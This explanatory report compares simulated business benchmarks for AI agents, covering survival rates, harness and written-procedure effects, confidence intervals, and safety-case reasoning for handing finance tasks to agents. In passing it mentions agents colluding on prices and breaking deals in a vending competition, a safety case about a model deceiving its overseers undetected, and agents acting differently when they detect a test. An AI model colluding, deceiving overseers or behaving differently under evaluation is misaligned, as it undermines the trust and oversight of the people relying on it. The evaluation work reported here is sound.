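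DeepSeek often applied the cleaning rule correctly. Late in the season, it identified that a booking needed three chairs but only one would be usable, because the others were due back on the day of the pickup. It then inferred from the booking's confirmed status that the shop could rent out chairs on the day they came back, and it wrote this mistaken rule into its notes for the next day. The chairs came back on time but were still in cleaning when the customer arrived.

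Such failures were common among the weaker agents. Each evening, Huang and colleagues checked whether the shop could expect to have enough equipment for its pending bookings. About 6 to 9 per cent of the bookings checked were short of equipment for GPT 6.1 Sol, GPT 6 Luna and Opus 5.5, compared with 21 to 34 per cent for the other four models. Among those four weaker models, 14 to 20 per cent of new confirmations took equipment from a booking the agent had already accepted, compared with 2 to 5 per cent among the three stronger ones.

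Even GPT 6.1 Sol rented out its only long-lasting lantern to two customers for overlapping dates. It accepted the second booking just after looking up the original one. The second customer collected the lantern first, so the shop had to cancel the original booking.

GLM paid 1,315 yuan more than Calendar in compensation for broken bookings, and it finished 1,351 yuan behind. Opus 5.5 kept most of its promises but still lost to the rule, mainly because its prices were too low. Huang and colleagues found 77 bookings that Opus 5.5 and GPT 6.1 Sol had both delivered on terms that differed only in price, and Opus had charged less for 75 of them. After customers turned down quotes, Opus repeatedly wrote in its notes that it should lower prices.

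A treasury agent could make the same kind of mistake with money, for example by counting one cash balance towards both a supplier payment on Friday and a loan repayment on Monday. Fixed software can prevent this by subtracting existing commitments from the balance before it lets the agent make another. Calendar makes a similar check before each booking. Huang and colleagues suggest testing decision support that combines such dependable checks with a selective review of whether each commitment is still worth keeping. DeepSeek could weigh one booking against another when it clearly identified the conflict. In one case, it paid 7.86 yuan to cancel a booking worth 13.20 yuan to save one worth 73.50 yuan.

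### Vending machines, an export shop and rival firms

Vending-Bench 2, from the AI safety testing company Andon Labs, gives an agent $500 and one simulated vending machine to run for a year. Suppliers may overcharge, deliver late or not deliver at all, and customers ask for refunds. The score is the average year-end bank balance over five runs. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs calculates that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, but no human players have confirmed this estimate. An undated leaderboard in *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* ranks Claude Sonnet 4.6 first with $7,204 and GPT-5.4 second with $6,144.

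GPT-5.4 multiplied its money twelvefold in the vending machine simulation but ran out of cash in every EnterpriseArena run. A vending machine brings in money steadily once the agent has found a decent supplier and products that sell. With the simulated lender in EnterpriseArena, the agent had to raise funds while its bank balance still looked healthy.

*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a larger vending business to run for 180 days, with 20 machines, a shared warehouse and 40,000 yuan. It bases demand for each product on sales records from a real vending company. Stock takes three days to arrive, each visit to a machine costs 35 yuan, and unsold food expires. The baseline follows textbook inventory formulas and uses only information the agents can see. It ended with 211,000 yuan, and its results barely changed across three random seeds.

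Shi and colleagues tested five models three times each. All 15 runs ended with more than the starting capital, but only GPT-6.1 Sol beat the baseline, with an average of 309,000 yuan. The other four averaged between 92,000 and 148,000 yuan. Growth slowed over time in 13 of the 15 runs, sometimes because an agent kept a habit that no longer suited the business. One Kimi K3 agent bought the same bundle of 21 products six times in about a month, although some of the products were not selling at all. The agent also ordered 80 more units of one product when the warehouse already held 2,158.

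In *Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026), a simulation from the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba, an agent runs an export shop with $80,000. Fifteen models ran the shop ten times each, and 51 per cent of the runs lost money. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with an average final net worth of $188,488. A fixed strategy designed by human experts reached $436,195 with the same information. It was much more elaborate than the other baselines, continually updating its estimates of demand and using them to move money between products. It was also the best of several strategies that Pan and colleagues wrote for their own simulation, so part of its lead may come from selecting the best one.

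In one Business Arena run, a GPT-5.5 agent recovered from a cash crisis. By day 19, it had no cash and about $90,000 tied up in stock, including two products that hardly anyone was buying. The agent stopped the program it had written to run the shop. It then sold off the slow stock, paused advertising, passed some shipping costs on to buyers and set new prices that covered its costs. The shop stayed in business, but it had stock to sell, while the lender in EnterpriseArena had nothing comparable.

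*CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) places eight companies in the same simulated market for 500 days, each starting with $500,000. In 27 such markets, it compared eight models with a fixed rule that the researchers had selected beforehand in 75 separate simulated worlds. GPT-6 Astra gained $117,000 on average, GPT-5.6 Sol $98,000 and Qwen 3.8 Max $8,000. The rule lost $47,000, but the other five models lost more. ByteDance's Doubao Seed 1.8 lost the most, an average of $435,000.

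CEO-Bench's baseline benefited from its search in the test market, but OutfitterBench, AutoVend and CEO Arena avoid the most obvious forms of that advantage. Their fixed rules still beat four of seven models in both worlds of OutfitterBench, four of five in AutoVend and five of eight in CEO Arena. Consistency may be one reason, since a rule applies the same check on day 400 as on day one, while several agents made a correct check early on and later dropped it. The simulations also suit rules because their designers decide in advance what can happen, and none of them includes anything like the supplier's email about a new bank account.

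### Whether newer models have closed the gap

Some of OpenAI's recent models have beaten the simple baselines. In OutfitterBench, GPT-6.1 Sol added more than twice as much value as Calendar, though GPT-6 Luna still trailed Calendar on average. In AutoVend, GPT-6.1 Sol beat the inventory rule in all three runs and finished 47 per cent ahead. In CEO Arena, GPT-6 Astra finished $164,000 ahead of the fixed rule. Because the simulations and baselines differ, the pattern is unlikely to be a result of one simulator's design.

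Recent models from other developers have not caught up to the same extent. Opus 5.5 lost to Calendar in both worlds, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 ended AutoVend with less than half the rule's assets. None of the papers tested the newer Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4 Neon.

The gap between agents and skilled human strategies was much wider when researchers last measured it. The best agent in Business Arena earned less than half as much as the experts' strategy, but that test predates the GPT-6 models. On Vending-Bench, the highest recent figure is Claude Opus 5's average of $11,182 in August 2026, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). That is under a fifth of the $63,000 estimate. But Opus 5 was competing with two other agents on the same street, and they could coordinate prices by email, so the two figures are for different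 tasks.

Newer models don't always manage a business better. In Andon Labs' *Learnings from testing Claude Opus 4.8* (2026), Opus 4.8 did much worse on Vending-Bench than the older Opus 4.7. But in CEO-Bench, Opus 4.8's best run ended with 34 times as much cash as Opus 4.7's best run. More computation doesn't always help, either. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, the model did better on Vending-Bench at "high effort" than at the maximum setting, or any other. CEO-Bench ran every model at its maximum, so some might have done better at a lower setting.

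### What counts as failure

The simulations define failure and success in such different ways that their headline figures can't go into one ranking.

| Simulation | What ends a run early | What the final score counts | Outcome for the agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| EnterpriseArena | Cash below zero | Revenue and cash, with no deduction for debt | About 17% of runs survived |
| CEO-Bench | Cash below zero | Cash only | 48% survived |
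| OutfitterBench | Insolvency | Cash and equipment, minus what the shop owes | All 14 runs survived and 10 gained value |
| Vending-Bench 2 | Ten days of unpaid fees | Bank balance | The top five models averaged about $5,500 to $7,200 |
| AutoVend | No run ended early | Cash and unexpired stock at cost | All 15 runs gained value |
| Business Arena | A run can continue with no cash | Net worth, with leftover stock at a discount | 51% of runs lost money |
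| CEO Arena | Cash below zero | Cash and stock, minus the company's initial value | 93% survived and 67% lost value |

In CEO Arena, only 16 of the 216 companies went bankrupt, but 145 were worth less at the end than at the start. The 216 include the companies that the fixed rule ran, none of which went bankrupt. Survival doesn't show that a company made a profit, because an agent with plenty of starting cash can lose money slowly and still reach the last day.

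How a simulation treats missed payments matters most for liquidity. The vending machine's operator owes a daily $2 fee and can miss it for ten days before the simulation stops. EnterpriseArena and CEO-Bench allow no delay, so a company that falls a dollar short the day before a large receipt fails just like one that has nothing coming in. Real companies fall between the two, since a supplier may accept a late payment but employees and lenders are much less likely to.

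The scoring formula can also hide or expose a poor decision. AutoVend values unexpired stock at its purchase cost, so Kimi's 2,158 surplus units still counted in full on the day it ordered 80 more. CEO-Bench would have valued them at zero. OutfitterBench deducts customers' deposits, so an agent can't improve its score by collecting money it will have to return.

Business Arena is unusual in fining shops that break the law by trading in a country without the required approvals. Shops run by MiniMax M2.5 paid an average of $51,750 in fines, almost two-thirds of their starting capital, while those run by Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 paid none. In a simulation without such fines, the final balance would not have shown these violations.

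## Retests that kept the model and changed the harness

Retesting the same model in a different harness is one way to find out whether the low scores in these simulations come from the model or the harness. In September 2026, Lu and colleagues added written procedures to a plain harness in EnterpriseArena, and more of the simulated lenders survived. Chen and colleagues moved two of the models in CEO-Bench into well-known coding harnesses, and both did worse.

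### How a written procedure becomes advice

Lu and colleagues at Google store a procedure as a "Procedural Graph", a map of steps connected by arrows. A step can be a tool call, a piece of reasoning or a state such as the start of a month. Most arrows have three short notes on when to follow the arrow, how to do so and what to avoid. The graph in their main EnterpriseArena experiment had only 11 steps and 13 arrows.

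Their example from financial planning is an arrow from a cash forecast to a funding request. It applies when the forecast shows that cash will run out sooner than the company's safety margin allows. The guidance is to request funding early, because the money takes time to arrive. The pitfall is sending a second request while the first is still pending.

Suppose the safety margin is 12 months and the agent's forecast shows 10. The harness matches the forecast, the agent's latest tool call, to a step in the graph and picks out the arrows leading from it, up to two steps ahead. In a separate call, it gives the same language model the notes on those arrows and the agent's last few steps, and the model writes advice, such as to request funding this month. The harness adds the advice to the agent's prompt. The agent can still ignore it, unlike an approval rule enforced by software.

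The graph is revised by trial and error, while the language model stays the same. After a batch of training runs, the model compares the failures with the successes and proposes steps or arrows to add or delete. The harness tries the revised graph on separate validation runs and keeps it if it does at least as well as the old one. Otherwise it restores the old graph and records the rejected change, so that the model is less likely to propose it again.

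### Survival with and without the graph

Lu and colleagues compared the graph with the plain harness and with two simpler kinds of memory. One shows the agent similar past runs, and the other gives it summaries of past runs. Each survival rate in the table comes from 50 test runs.

| Model | Plain harness | Similar past runs | Summaries of past runs | Procedural Graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44% | 50% | 56% | 58% |
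| Grok 4.1 Fast | 26% | 28% | 16% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 6% | 22% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro went from three survivors to 17, a change too large to attribute to chance. Sonnet and Grok each gained seven survivors. Those gains are less certain because, if the runs are independent, two equally good harnesses would show a difference that large more than 10% of the time. For Sonnet, one more run survived with the graph than with the simple summaries.

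Most of Gemini 3.1 Pro's improvement came after the severe crisis in month 59. With the plain harness, 19 companies reached that month, but only four lasted until the next crisis in month 112. With the graph, 27 reached month 59 and 23 of them lasted until month 112.

Higher survival did not always mean a more valuable company. Sonnet's average score fell from $78.9 million to $70.4 million with the graph. This average includes failed runs up to the month they failed.

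### Ten rounds with Gemini 3.5 Flash

Gemini 3.5 Flash never survived to the end in the main experiment, even with the graph. In a separate experiment, Lu and colleagues gave the same model ten rounds to build a new graph from scratch. Survival on test runs rose from none of 20 companies to 17 of 20 (85 per cent). With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60 to 97 per cent, but chance can't explain the improvement.

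The first two rounds brought most of the gain. In round one, Flash wrote a monthly routine of checking the bank balance, forecasting cash, saving a note, looking up the market and then deciding whether to raise money. Survival on the validation runs rose from zero to 45 per cent. Round two added a step to reread the notes at the start of each month, and survival reached 80 per cent. The same routine would have shown GPT-5.4 its true balance every month in the March tests.

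None of the changes proposed in rounds three to six were applied to the graph. In round seven, Flash deleted the option to pass, which left a choice each month between requesting funding and closing the books. The two human experts had followed nearly the same pattern. A further change in round eight brought validation survival to 90 per cent.

Flash also searched much less with the new routine. It made about 19 tool calls a month without a graph, often repeating the same queries, and about three with the final graph.

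The graph from round seven did better on the test runs, at 95 per cent, but Lu and colleagues report 85 per cent because that is the rate for the graph their method finally selected. Choosing the graph with the best test score afterwards would have overstated how well the method works.

### Why asking early made the difference

Funding arrives after a delay, so an agent that seeks it only in an emergency is usually too late. Lu and colleagues show this with three agents, all built on Grok 4.1 Fast, that faced the first crisis in the same simulated company.

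The agent in the plain harness had $14.2 million in month 31, after losing about $7.4 million in a month, but it wrote that there was "no bankruptcy risk" and closed the books. In month 32 it had $6.2 million and asked for $20 million in equity. By month 33 it had $683,000 and tried to borrow $10 million, but the simulator rejected the loan request because its equity request was still pending. Even if investors had agreed to provide the equity, the money would probably have arrived too late.

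The agent with the graph asked for equity in month 27. It received $28.8 million in month 30, which brought its cash to $47.6 million, and immediately asked for another $50 million. It closed the books each month while it waited, and the company survived all 132 months. Money from a successful request in month 27 arrives by month 33 at the latest, about when the other company was running out of cash.

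The third agent, which had summaries of past events, detected that its cash was running low but lacked a correct procedure for dealing with it. It kept sending new requests while an earlier one was pending, and it asked for $18 when the figure in its reasoning was $18 million.

Three examples can't show how common each behaviour is. The averages from the main experiment suggest that the amount raised matters less than one might expect. Sonnet survived more often with the graph, even though it raised $130 million per run with it and $152 million without it. Gemini 3.1 Pro also survived more often with summaries than in the plain harness, despite raising less. These results would make sense if timing mattered more than the total, but the averages don't show when the models made each request.

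### When written procedures do harm

A procedure can also make an agent worse. Lu and colleagues tested a human expert's graph on MultiChallenge, which measures how well a model keeps track of instructions over a long conversation. The graph cut Flash's success rate from 87.5 to 58.9 per cent. Repeatedly revising and testing the graph then raised the rate to 92.9 per cent.

Evidence from other kinds of work is also mixed. *SkillBuffBench* (Dong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier benchmark, SkillsBench, which tested agents on 87 tasks with and without written procedures. Procedures that people had selected for the task raised the average score by 16.6 percentage points, but scores fell on 13 tasks. Procedures that the models wrote for themselves did not work as well. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026), however, agents that saved their own notes on workflows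 and troubleshooting succeeded more often on all three business software platforms tested, though the gains varied.

Flash also wrote its own procedures, and they worked very well in EnterpriseArena, possibly because the agent adopted each revision only after it passed a trial on separate runs. A finance team that lets an agent rewrite its own instructions would need a similar trial, since a bad rule could otherwise affect every later decision.

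### Two coding harnesses that made results worse

Chen and colleagues ran most of their CEO-Bench tests in a minimal harness of their own. It gives the agent a folder, a command line, and tools to read and edit files. At the start of each simulated week, it clears the agent's history and keeps only the original instructions and a memory file that the agent can edit. They built this harness after finding that two open-source harnesses, OpenCode and Pi, could not manage the agent's working memory reliably for 500 days.

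Chen and colleagues then ran Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the coding harnesses that Anthropic and OpenAI make for their own models. Both agents took far fewer turns per simulated day and got worse results. The researchers suspect that the harnesses' built-in instructions caused the change, but they could not inspect the full workings of either harness. Those instructions are written for software engineering, where a task usually ends once the code works, but running a company requires attention even on days when nothing seems wrong.

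Some of the drop in cash could be bad luck. GPT-5.6 Sol had already failed twice in the minimal harness, so one more poor run would not be surprising. Chance is less likely to explain the fall in activity, which happened with both models.

These results suggest that a harness has to suit the job as well as the model, so a developer's own harness may not be the safest choice for its model.

### A rate for the whole system

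A survival rate therefore applies to a particular combination of model, harness and written procedure. In the plain harness, Gemini 3.5 Flash had the lowest rate of the four models that Lu and colleagues tested, at zero. With the graph from the ten-round experiment, its rate was 85 per cent, higher than any in the main experiment. The other three models never went through the same ten rounds, so this doesn't show that Flash is the best. But a treasurer who compared Flash's zero with Sonnet's 44 per cent would have learned little about how either would perform in a better harness.

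Published comparisons often can't separate the effect of the model from that of the harness. According to Dong and colleagues, most either pair each model with its developer's harness or test several models in a single harness. In the first case, a difference in scores may come from the harness. In the second, the ranking may hold only for the harness used.

Dong and colleagues plan to run each of 11 models in each of four harnesses, with different access to written procedures and with memory on and off. Even with four tasks and three repeats, that comes to 3,168 runs, and they have not yet published results. A company only needs to test the combination it intends to use, but it would have to repeat the test after changing the model, the harness or the procedure.

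### Whether the procedure would work at another company

The main objection to the EnterpriseArena results is that the agents learned their procedures in the same simulated world where Lu and colleagues tested them. The test runs used new random seeds, which changed the company's monthly fortunes, but the crises always came in the same months and the funding rules did not change. The 85 per cent survival rate shows that agents using the procedure can survive new random variation when the crisis dates and funding rules stay the same. A different company would have different lenders and costs, and its crises would come at different times.

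Some of what Flash learned would probably carry over to a real treasury team, where checking the balance, comparing it with a forecast and asking for money early are ordinary good practice. Other parts are more specific to the simulator. The change in round eight was an instruction to end the routine after a funding request, because the simulator then moves to the next month. Deleting the option to pass makes sense only where the agent can always close the books instead. A real finance team closes them at the end of a month or quarter, and on many days the right decision about funding is to do nothing.

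Agents may also have learned from the graph when to expect a crisis. In month 30, two months before the first crisis, the Grok agent with the graph referred to a "projected contraction". It may have drawn that from market data, its own forecast, or advice in the graph that reflected earlier runs that failed around that time.

Even within the simulator, some changes helped in one set of runs but not in another. In round three, Flash lowered the cash level at which the agent should seek funding. This helped in some training runs, but survival on the validation runs fell from 80 to 65 per cent. The drop amounts to only three companies, so it could be chance. Still, a company would expect to set this kind of threshold itself.

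A real company also can't learn the way Flash did, through ten rounds that used about 400 training and validation runs, many of which ended in bankruptcy. A finance department would need a simulator of its own business to gain comparable experience, and any error in that simulator could end up in the procedure. Lu and colleagues leave the question of how well their graphs transfer to other models and tools to future work. A more direct test for a treasurer would be to build a graph under one set of crises and then use it in a different business, with crises at different times.

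## What a survival rate can and cannot prove about readiness

Gemini 3.5 Flash kept 17 of 20 simulated lenders in business for 11 years using a procedure it wrote for itself. A company considering giving such an agent control over its funding would want to know how precise that figure is and whether it would hold outside the simulator. Statistics can establish the precision, but inferring that the result would hold for a real company takes an argument with several steps, some of which are weak.

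### How little five runs can show

An observed survival rate estimates the agent's true rate, the share of runs it would survive if testers could repeat the simulation indefinitely. A 95 per cent confidence interval is a range of plausible true rates. If testers repeated the whole experiment many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95 per cent of the intervals would contain the true rate.

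GPT-5.4, for example, failed all five of its runs in EnterpriseArena. If its true survival rate were 52 per cent, it would still fail five times in a row about 2.5 per cent of the time (0.48⁵). Any higher rate would make five failures less likely, so the exact interval stops at 52 per cent. Similar calculations give the other ranges in the table.

| CFO | Runs survived | Observed rate | Exact 95% interval |
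|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4 of 5 | 80% | 28 to 99% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 of 5 | 20% | 1 to 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 5 | 0% | 0 to 52% |
| Two human experts | 2 of 2 | 100% | 16 to 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, March test | probably 1 of 2 | 50% | 1 to 99% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, retest in the plain harness | 3 of 50 | 6% | 1 to 17% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash with its own procedure | 17 of 20 | 85% | 62 to 97% |

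Chance alone could explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro's two results seem to conflict. An agent with a true survival rate of 6 per cent would survive at least once in two runs about 12 per cent of the time. The simulator may also have changed between the tests.

Qwen3.5-9B's lead over Claude Haiku 4.5 is also uncertain. Two equally good agents could differ by three or more surviving runs by chance up to about one time in nine, depending on their true survival rate. But Qwen's result is probably not pure luck. If all 11 models had the same true survival rate of 17 per cent, the chance that any of them would survive at least four of five runs would be only about 4 per cent.

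The row for the human experts is based on treating them as a random sample of finance professionals, but they may have had an advantage over others in the profession. Han and colleagues had two experts check the simulator's financial results, and those two had the same lengths of experience as the two who managed the simulated company. If they were the same people, they may have known how the company behaves before they managed it.

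Many AI evaluations use a simpler formula, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, but it is unreliable in tests this small. For four survivors in five runs, it gives a range of 45 to 115 per cent. For none in five, it gives a range of zero width, which implies that the agent could never survive. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the formula on simulated results. Even with 100 results per test, its 95 per cent intervals contained the true rate only 92.5 per cent of the time.

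Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, because exact intervals tend to be wider than necessary. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also recommends the Wilson interval for pass-or-fail data. For four survivors in five runs, the Wilson interval is 38 to 96 per cent, which is narrower than the exact interval but would hardly change a treasurer's decision.

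A test needs many runs to show that failure is rare. An agent with a failure rate of 1 per cent has a 0.99ⁿ chance of completing n runs without failing, which drops below 5 per cent at 299 runs. So 299 runs without a failure are enough to conclude, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below 1 per cent. If one run fails, the test needs 473 runs in total. Showing a failure rate below 10 per cent takes only 29 runs without a failure, but showing one below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000.

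A company about to give an agent authority over tens of millions of dollars could afford a larger test. According to Chen and colleagues, Claude Fable 5's best run in CEO-Bench cost $265 in model fees, so 299 runs at that price would cost about $79,000.

### Turning 11 years into a monthly risk

Simulations of different lengths are easier to compare if their survival rates become monthly risks. If the risk of running out of cash is the same every month, then

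monthly risk = 1 − S^(1/T)

where S is the survival rate and T is the number of months. The 16 per cent survival rate in EnterpriseArena, over 132 months, equals a risk of about 1.4 per cent a month, or 15 per cent a year. CEO-Bench's 48 per cent looks much better, but its runs last only 500 days. The monthly risk there is about 4.4 per cent, three times as high.

The conversion assumes a steady risk, but the risk in EnterpriseArena varies greatly. The table uses survival figures from Lu and colleagues to divide the 50 companies that Gemini 3.1 Pro ran in the plain harness by the crises in the retest.

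| Period | Companies at the start | Failures | Average monthly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to month 32 | 50 | 0 | 0% |
| Months 32 to 59 | 50 | 31 | 3.5% |
| Months 59 to 112 | 19 | 15 | 2.9% |
| Months 112 to 132 | 4 | 1 | 1.4% |
| Whole simulation | 50 | 47 | 2.1% |

At a steady monthly risk of 2.1 per cent, about half the companies would have gone bankrupt before month 32, but none did. The average therefore overstates the risk in the early years and understates it after the first crisis.

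Every other agent in Lu and colleagues' main experiment also reached month 32 in all of its runs, so all 800 runs, across four models and four kinds of harness, got that far without a failure. Yet the companies that Gemini 3.5 Flash ran in the plain harness lasted only 34 months on average, and none reached month 59. This agent, the worst in the experiment, would have had a perfect survival rate if the test had stopped after 30 months.

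A pilot in a real company has the same limitation. If an agent manages cash during a year when customers pay on time and banks are willing to lend, the result is weak evidence of how it would handle a recession.

### The steps from a score to a decision

To conclude from a high survival rate that an agent is ready for a job, a company has to accept five premises:

1. The simulated task resembles the job.
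2. The agent would get about the same score if testers repeated the test.
3. The system in the test is the system that the company will use.
4. The pass mark suits the harm that a failure would do.
5. The company's future will resemble the conditions in the test.

The conclusion fails if any one of them is false. People who review safety cases look for such weak points. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends writing counter-cases, which are arguments that the evidence does not justify the deployment. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had used test results to argue that a model lacked the abilities needed to deceive its overseers undetected. The reviewers' counter-case combined several gaps between what the tests measured and what the safety case claimed.

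### A finance chief without a board

Construct validity is how well a test measures what it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only about half of the papers offered evidence of construct validity, and 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. The business simulations are newer, but their designers face the same problems.

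Construct validity depends partly on whether the test covers all the important aspects of the job. EnterpriseArena covers only a few of a CFO's duties. The agent never pays a supplier, divides a budget or negotiates with a bank. CEO-Bench covers many more decisions, but Chen and colleagues left out compliance, security and fundraising to keep each run affordable.

EnterpriseArena's agent also has no board, colleagues or reviewer, which could bias the result in either direction. A board that received monthly cash figures would probably have intervened while GPT-5.4 let the money run down, so the same agent might do better in a real company. It might also do worse, because real colleagues send late or mistaken figures and press for more spending, while the simulator provides the correct bank balance on request.

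*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) applies a further check from psychology to AI. If two independently built tests are meant to measure the same ability, their scores should correlate strongly. GPT-5.4 did well with a vending machine but failed every time as the lender's CFO, and Claude Opus 4.8 did worse than its predecessor in one simulation and much better in another. These cases suggest that no single business simulation measures a general ability to run a business, though they are too few to measure the correlation between simulations.

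### Whether the agent would do the same again

More runs of the same test reduce the effect of chance, but they can't show how an agent reacts to small changes in its work. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues tested 15 models on general assistant tasks and simulated customer service. They ran each task five times, then repeated the tests with reworded instructions, faulty tools and different data formats. Most models coped well with the faults and new formats, but many did worse when the instructions were reworded.

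Rabanser and colleagues also found that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, although accuracy rose a good deal. Han and colleagues gave every agent the same instructions, so their results can't show whether a treasurer who phrased the task differently would get the same survival rate.

Two agents with the same survival rate can also differ in how predictable they are. Suppose one agent always survives in half of the simulated markets and always fails in the other half, while another has an even chance of surviving in each market. Both survive 50 per cent of the time. A company might learn which conditions cause the first agent to fail and take over when they appear, but it could not do that with the second.

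Rabanser and colleagues measure this difference with a consistency score:

consistency = (2p − 1)²

Here p is the agent's success rate on repeated attempts at one task, and the score is averaged over all tasks. An agent scores 1 on a task if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. CEO-Bench allows a rough calculation because every run had the same random seed. GPT-5.6 Sol finished once with $11.3 million and went bankrupt twice, so its consistency was (2 × ⅓ − 1)² = 0.11. Three runs are too few for a precise figure, but the agent's own choices must account for much of the difference between them.

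### The agent in the test and the agent at work

DeepMind's reviewers could not tell exactly what the tested system included. The deployed version might have had other tools and more text and records built up from its work. A finance agent in its third year likewise works from three years of its own notes, and one wrong rule in them can affect many later decisions, as happened with the double-booked chairs in OutfitterBench. A test that starts with an empty notepad and ends after a few weeks of simulated time would miss this.

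The company may also connect the agent to systems the simulator lacked, such as email or the payment platform. Each connection gives the agent new ways to fail. An agent may also behave differently if it detects that it is in a simulation.

### How high the pass mark should be

Han and colleagues set no pass mark, and no single figure would suit every use. Other industries base their standards on the harm a failure could cause. Rabanser and colleagues cite the American aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. They argue that the standard for an agent should also rise with how much it does alone. An agent that succeeds at 90 per cent of its tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be a useful assistant to someone who checks its work, but it would be unacceptable working alone.

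A company can use its own figures to work out a rough pass mark for the survival rate. Suppose an agent would save $300,000 a year, and running out of cash would cost the owners $20 million. The saving would offset an extra risk of up to 1.5 per cent a year (300,000 ÷ 20,000,000). If that were the only risk and it stayed the same for 11 years, the survival rate would be about 85 per cent (0.985¹¹).

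Gemini 3.5 Flash achieved exactly that break-even rate with its own procedure, but its interval of 62 to 97 per cent corresponds to a risk of 0.3 to 4.2 per cent a year. Twenty runs are too few to tell whether this agent would save the company money or cost it several times the saving.

The calculation also depends on what the company would do without the agent, since a company with a human treasurer can run out of cash too. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives an example built on this comparison, in which the developer claims that the AI system is at least as safe as a named alternative for a named task. The developer sets the largest acceptable difference in safety in advance, shows with statistical confidence that the system stays within it, and justifies the choice of alternative.

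Such a comparison also needs large samples. If an agent and a fixed borrowing rule both fail in 5 per cent of runs, a tester would need roughly 235 runs of each to have an 80 per cent chance of showing that the agent's failure rate is no more than five percentage points higher. The March results from EnterpriseArena include no fixed rule, and two human runs are far too few to use for comparison instead.

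### Average profit and the risk of ruin

The average company value over many runs can make a dangerous agent look better than a safe one. Suppose policy A gives a company a 90 per cent chance each year of growing by half and a 10 per cent chance of going bankrupt, while policy B makes it grow by 10 per cent every year. After ten years, companies that follow policy A are worth 20 times their starting value on average (1.35¹⁰), against 2.6 times for policy B. But 65 per cent of the companies that follow policy A have gone bankrupt, and the average comes entirely from the 35 per cent that survive, each worth nearly 58 times its starting value.

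An investor with small stakes in a hundred such companies might reasonably choose policy A. The employees and lenders of a single company can't spread the risk this way, and a company that fails in year three can't make up its losses in year four.

Lu and colleagues' retest showed the same conflict between average score and survival. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about $8.5 million higher on average in the plain harness than with the Procedural Graph, but 28 of its 50 companies failed in the plain harness, compared with 21 with the graph. Choosing the harness by average score would therefore have meant more bankruptcies.

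The scoring formula understates the harm of bankruptcy because it ignores lenders' losses. A bankrupt company scores zero whether it owes nothing or $50 million. Rabanser and colleagues deal with a similar problem by keeping safety out of their overall reliability score. They argue that an average would hide an agent that behaves safely 99 per cent of the time but does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1 per cent.

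In a survival rate, a company that narrowly avoids failure counts as a full success. If the simulation had ended in month 36, GPT-5.4's company would have survived, even though its cash had fallen to $1.9 million two months earlier. It helps to report the lowest cash balance in each run as well. In Han and colleagues' results, this balance averaged $14.3 million for the human experts and $9.6 million for Qwen3.5-9B. Because it measures how close every company came to failing, it provides more information than a count of survivors, even in a small test.

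### Many runs of one economy

The premise that the future will resemble the test is the hardest to defend. EnterpriseArena seems to replay the same economic history in every run, so even 300 runs would sample only one economy.

Bowyer and colleagues describe a similar problem in reading tests. Ten questions about one passage are less informative than ten questions about ten passages, because one misreading of the passage may make all ten answers wrong. The usual correction for questions grouped this way also gave unreliable confidence intervals in their small samples.

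Spreading the runs over several economies would help. The number of independent runs that a clustered test is worth is approximately

effective runs = N ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

where N is the total number of runs, m is the number in each economy, and r is the correlation between results in the same economy. Suppose a tester runs an agent 15 times in each of 20 economies and r is 0.3. The 300 runs are then worth about 58 independent ones. With a single economy, the tester can't even estimate r, because there is nothing to compare it with.

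Agents may also do better on replayed history than they would on future events. Han and colleagues replaced the calendar dates so that agents could not use memories of events such as the Covid-19 pandemic, but a model might still recognise a sudden jump in unemployment from its training data and guess what came next.

*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, 2026) argues that rankings based on overall scores do not transfer reliably to new settings, citing competitions in which the rankings changed between public and hidden tests. It proposes judging agents' configurations by predictive validity, the correlation between their ranks in the original test and their ranks in new conditions.

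A finance department could apply this idea by ranking several agents in a simulator and then ranking them again on its own data in shadow mode, while people still make the decisions. If the two rankings differed greatly, the simulator would be a poor guide for that company. Neither Han and colleagues nor Lu and colleagues report a comparison with real finance work.

### Misreading a low rate or a high one

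A survival rate of 16 per cent does not show that agents are unfit for limited tasks. The agents in EnterpriseArena controlled a company's funding alone for up to 11 years, which is close to full delegation. A treasurer may want only a draft cash forecast. In its first month, GPT-5.4 correctly identified that lending was draining the company's cash, and a person reading that analysis could have acted on it.

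A limited task also has different economics. If a draft saves $200 of staff time and correcting a bad one costs $1,000, the agent is worth using if fewer than one draft in five is bad and the reviewer catches the bad ones. The low survival rate doesn't show that an agent can meet this standard either. GPT-5.4 later relied on a forecast with a doubtful lending rate, so the company would have to test the forecasts directly.

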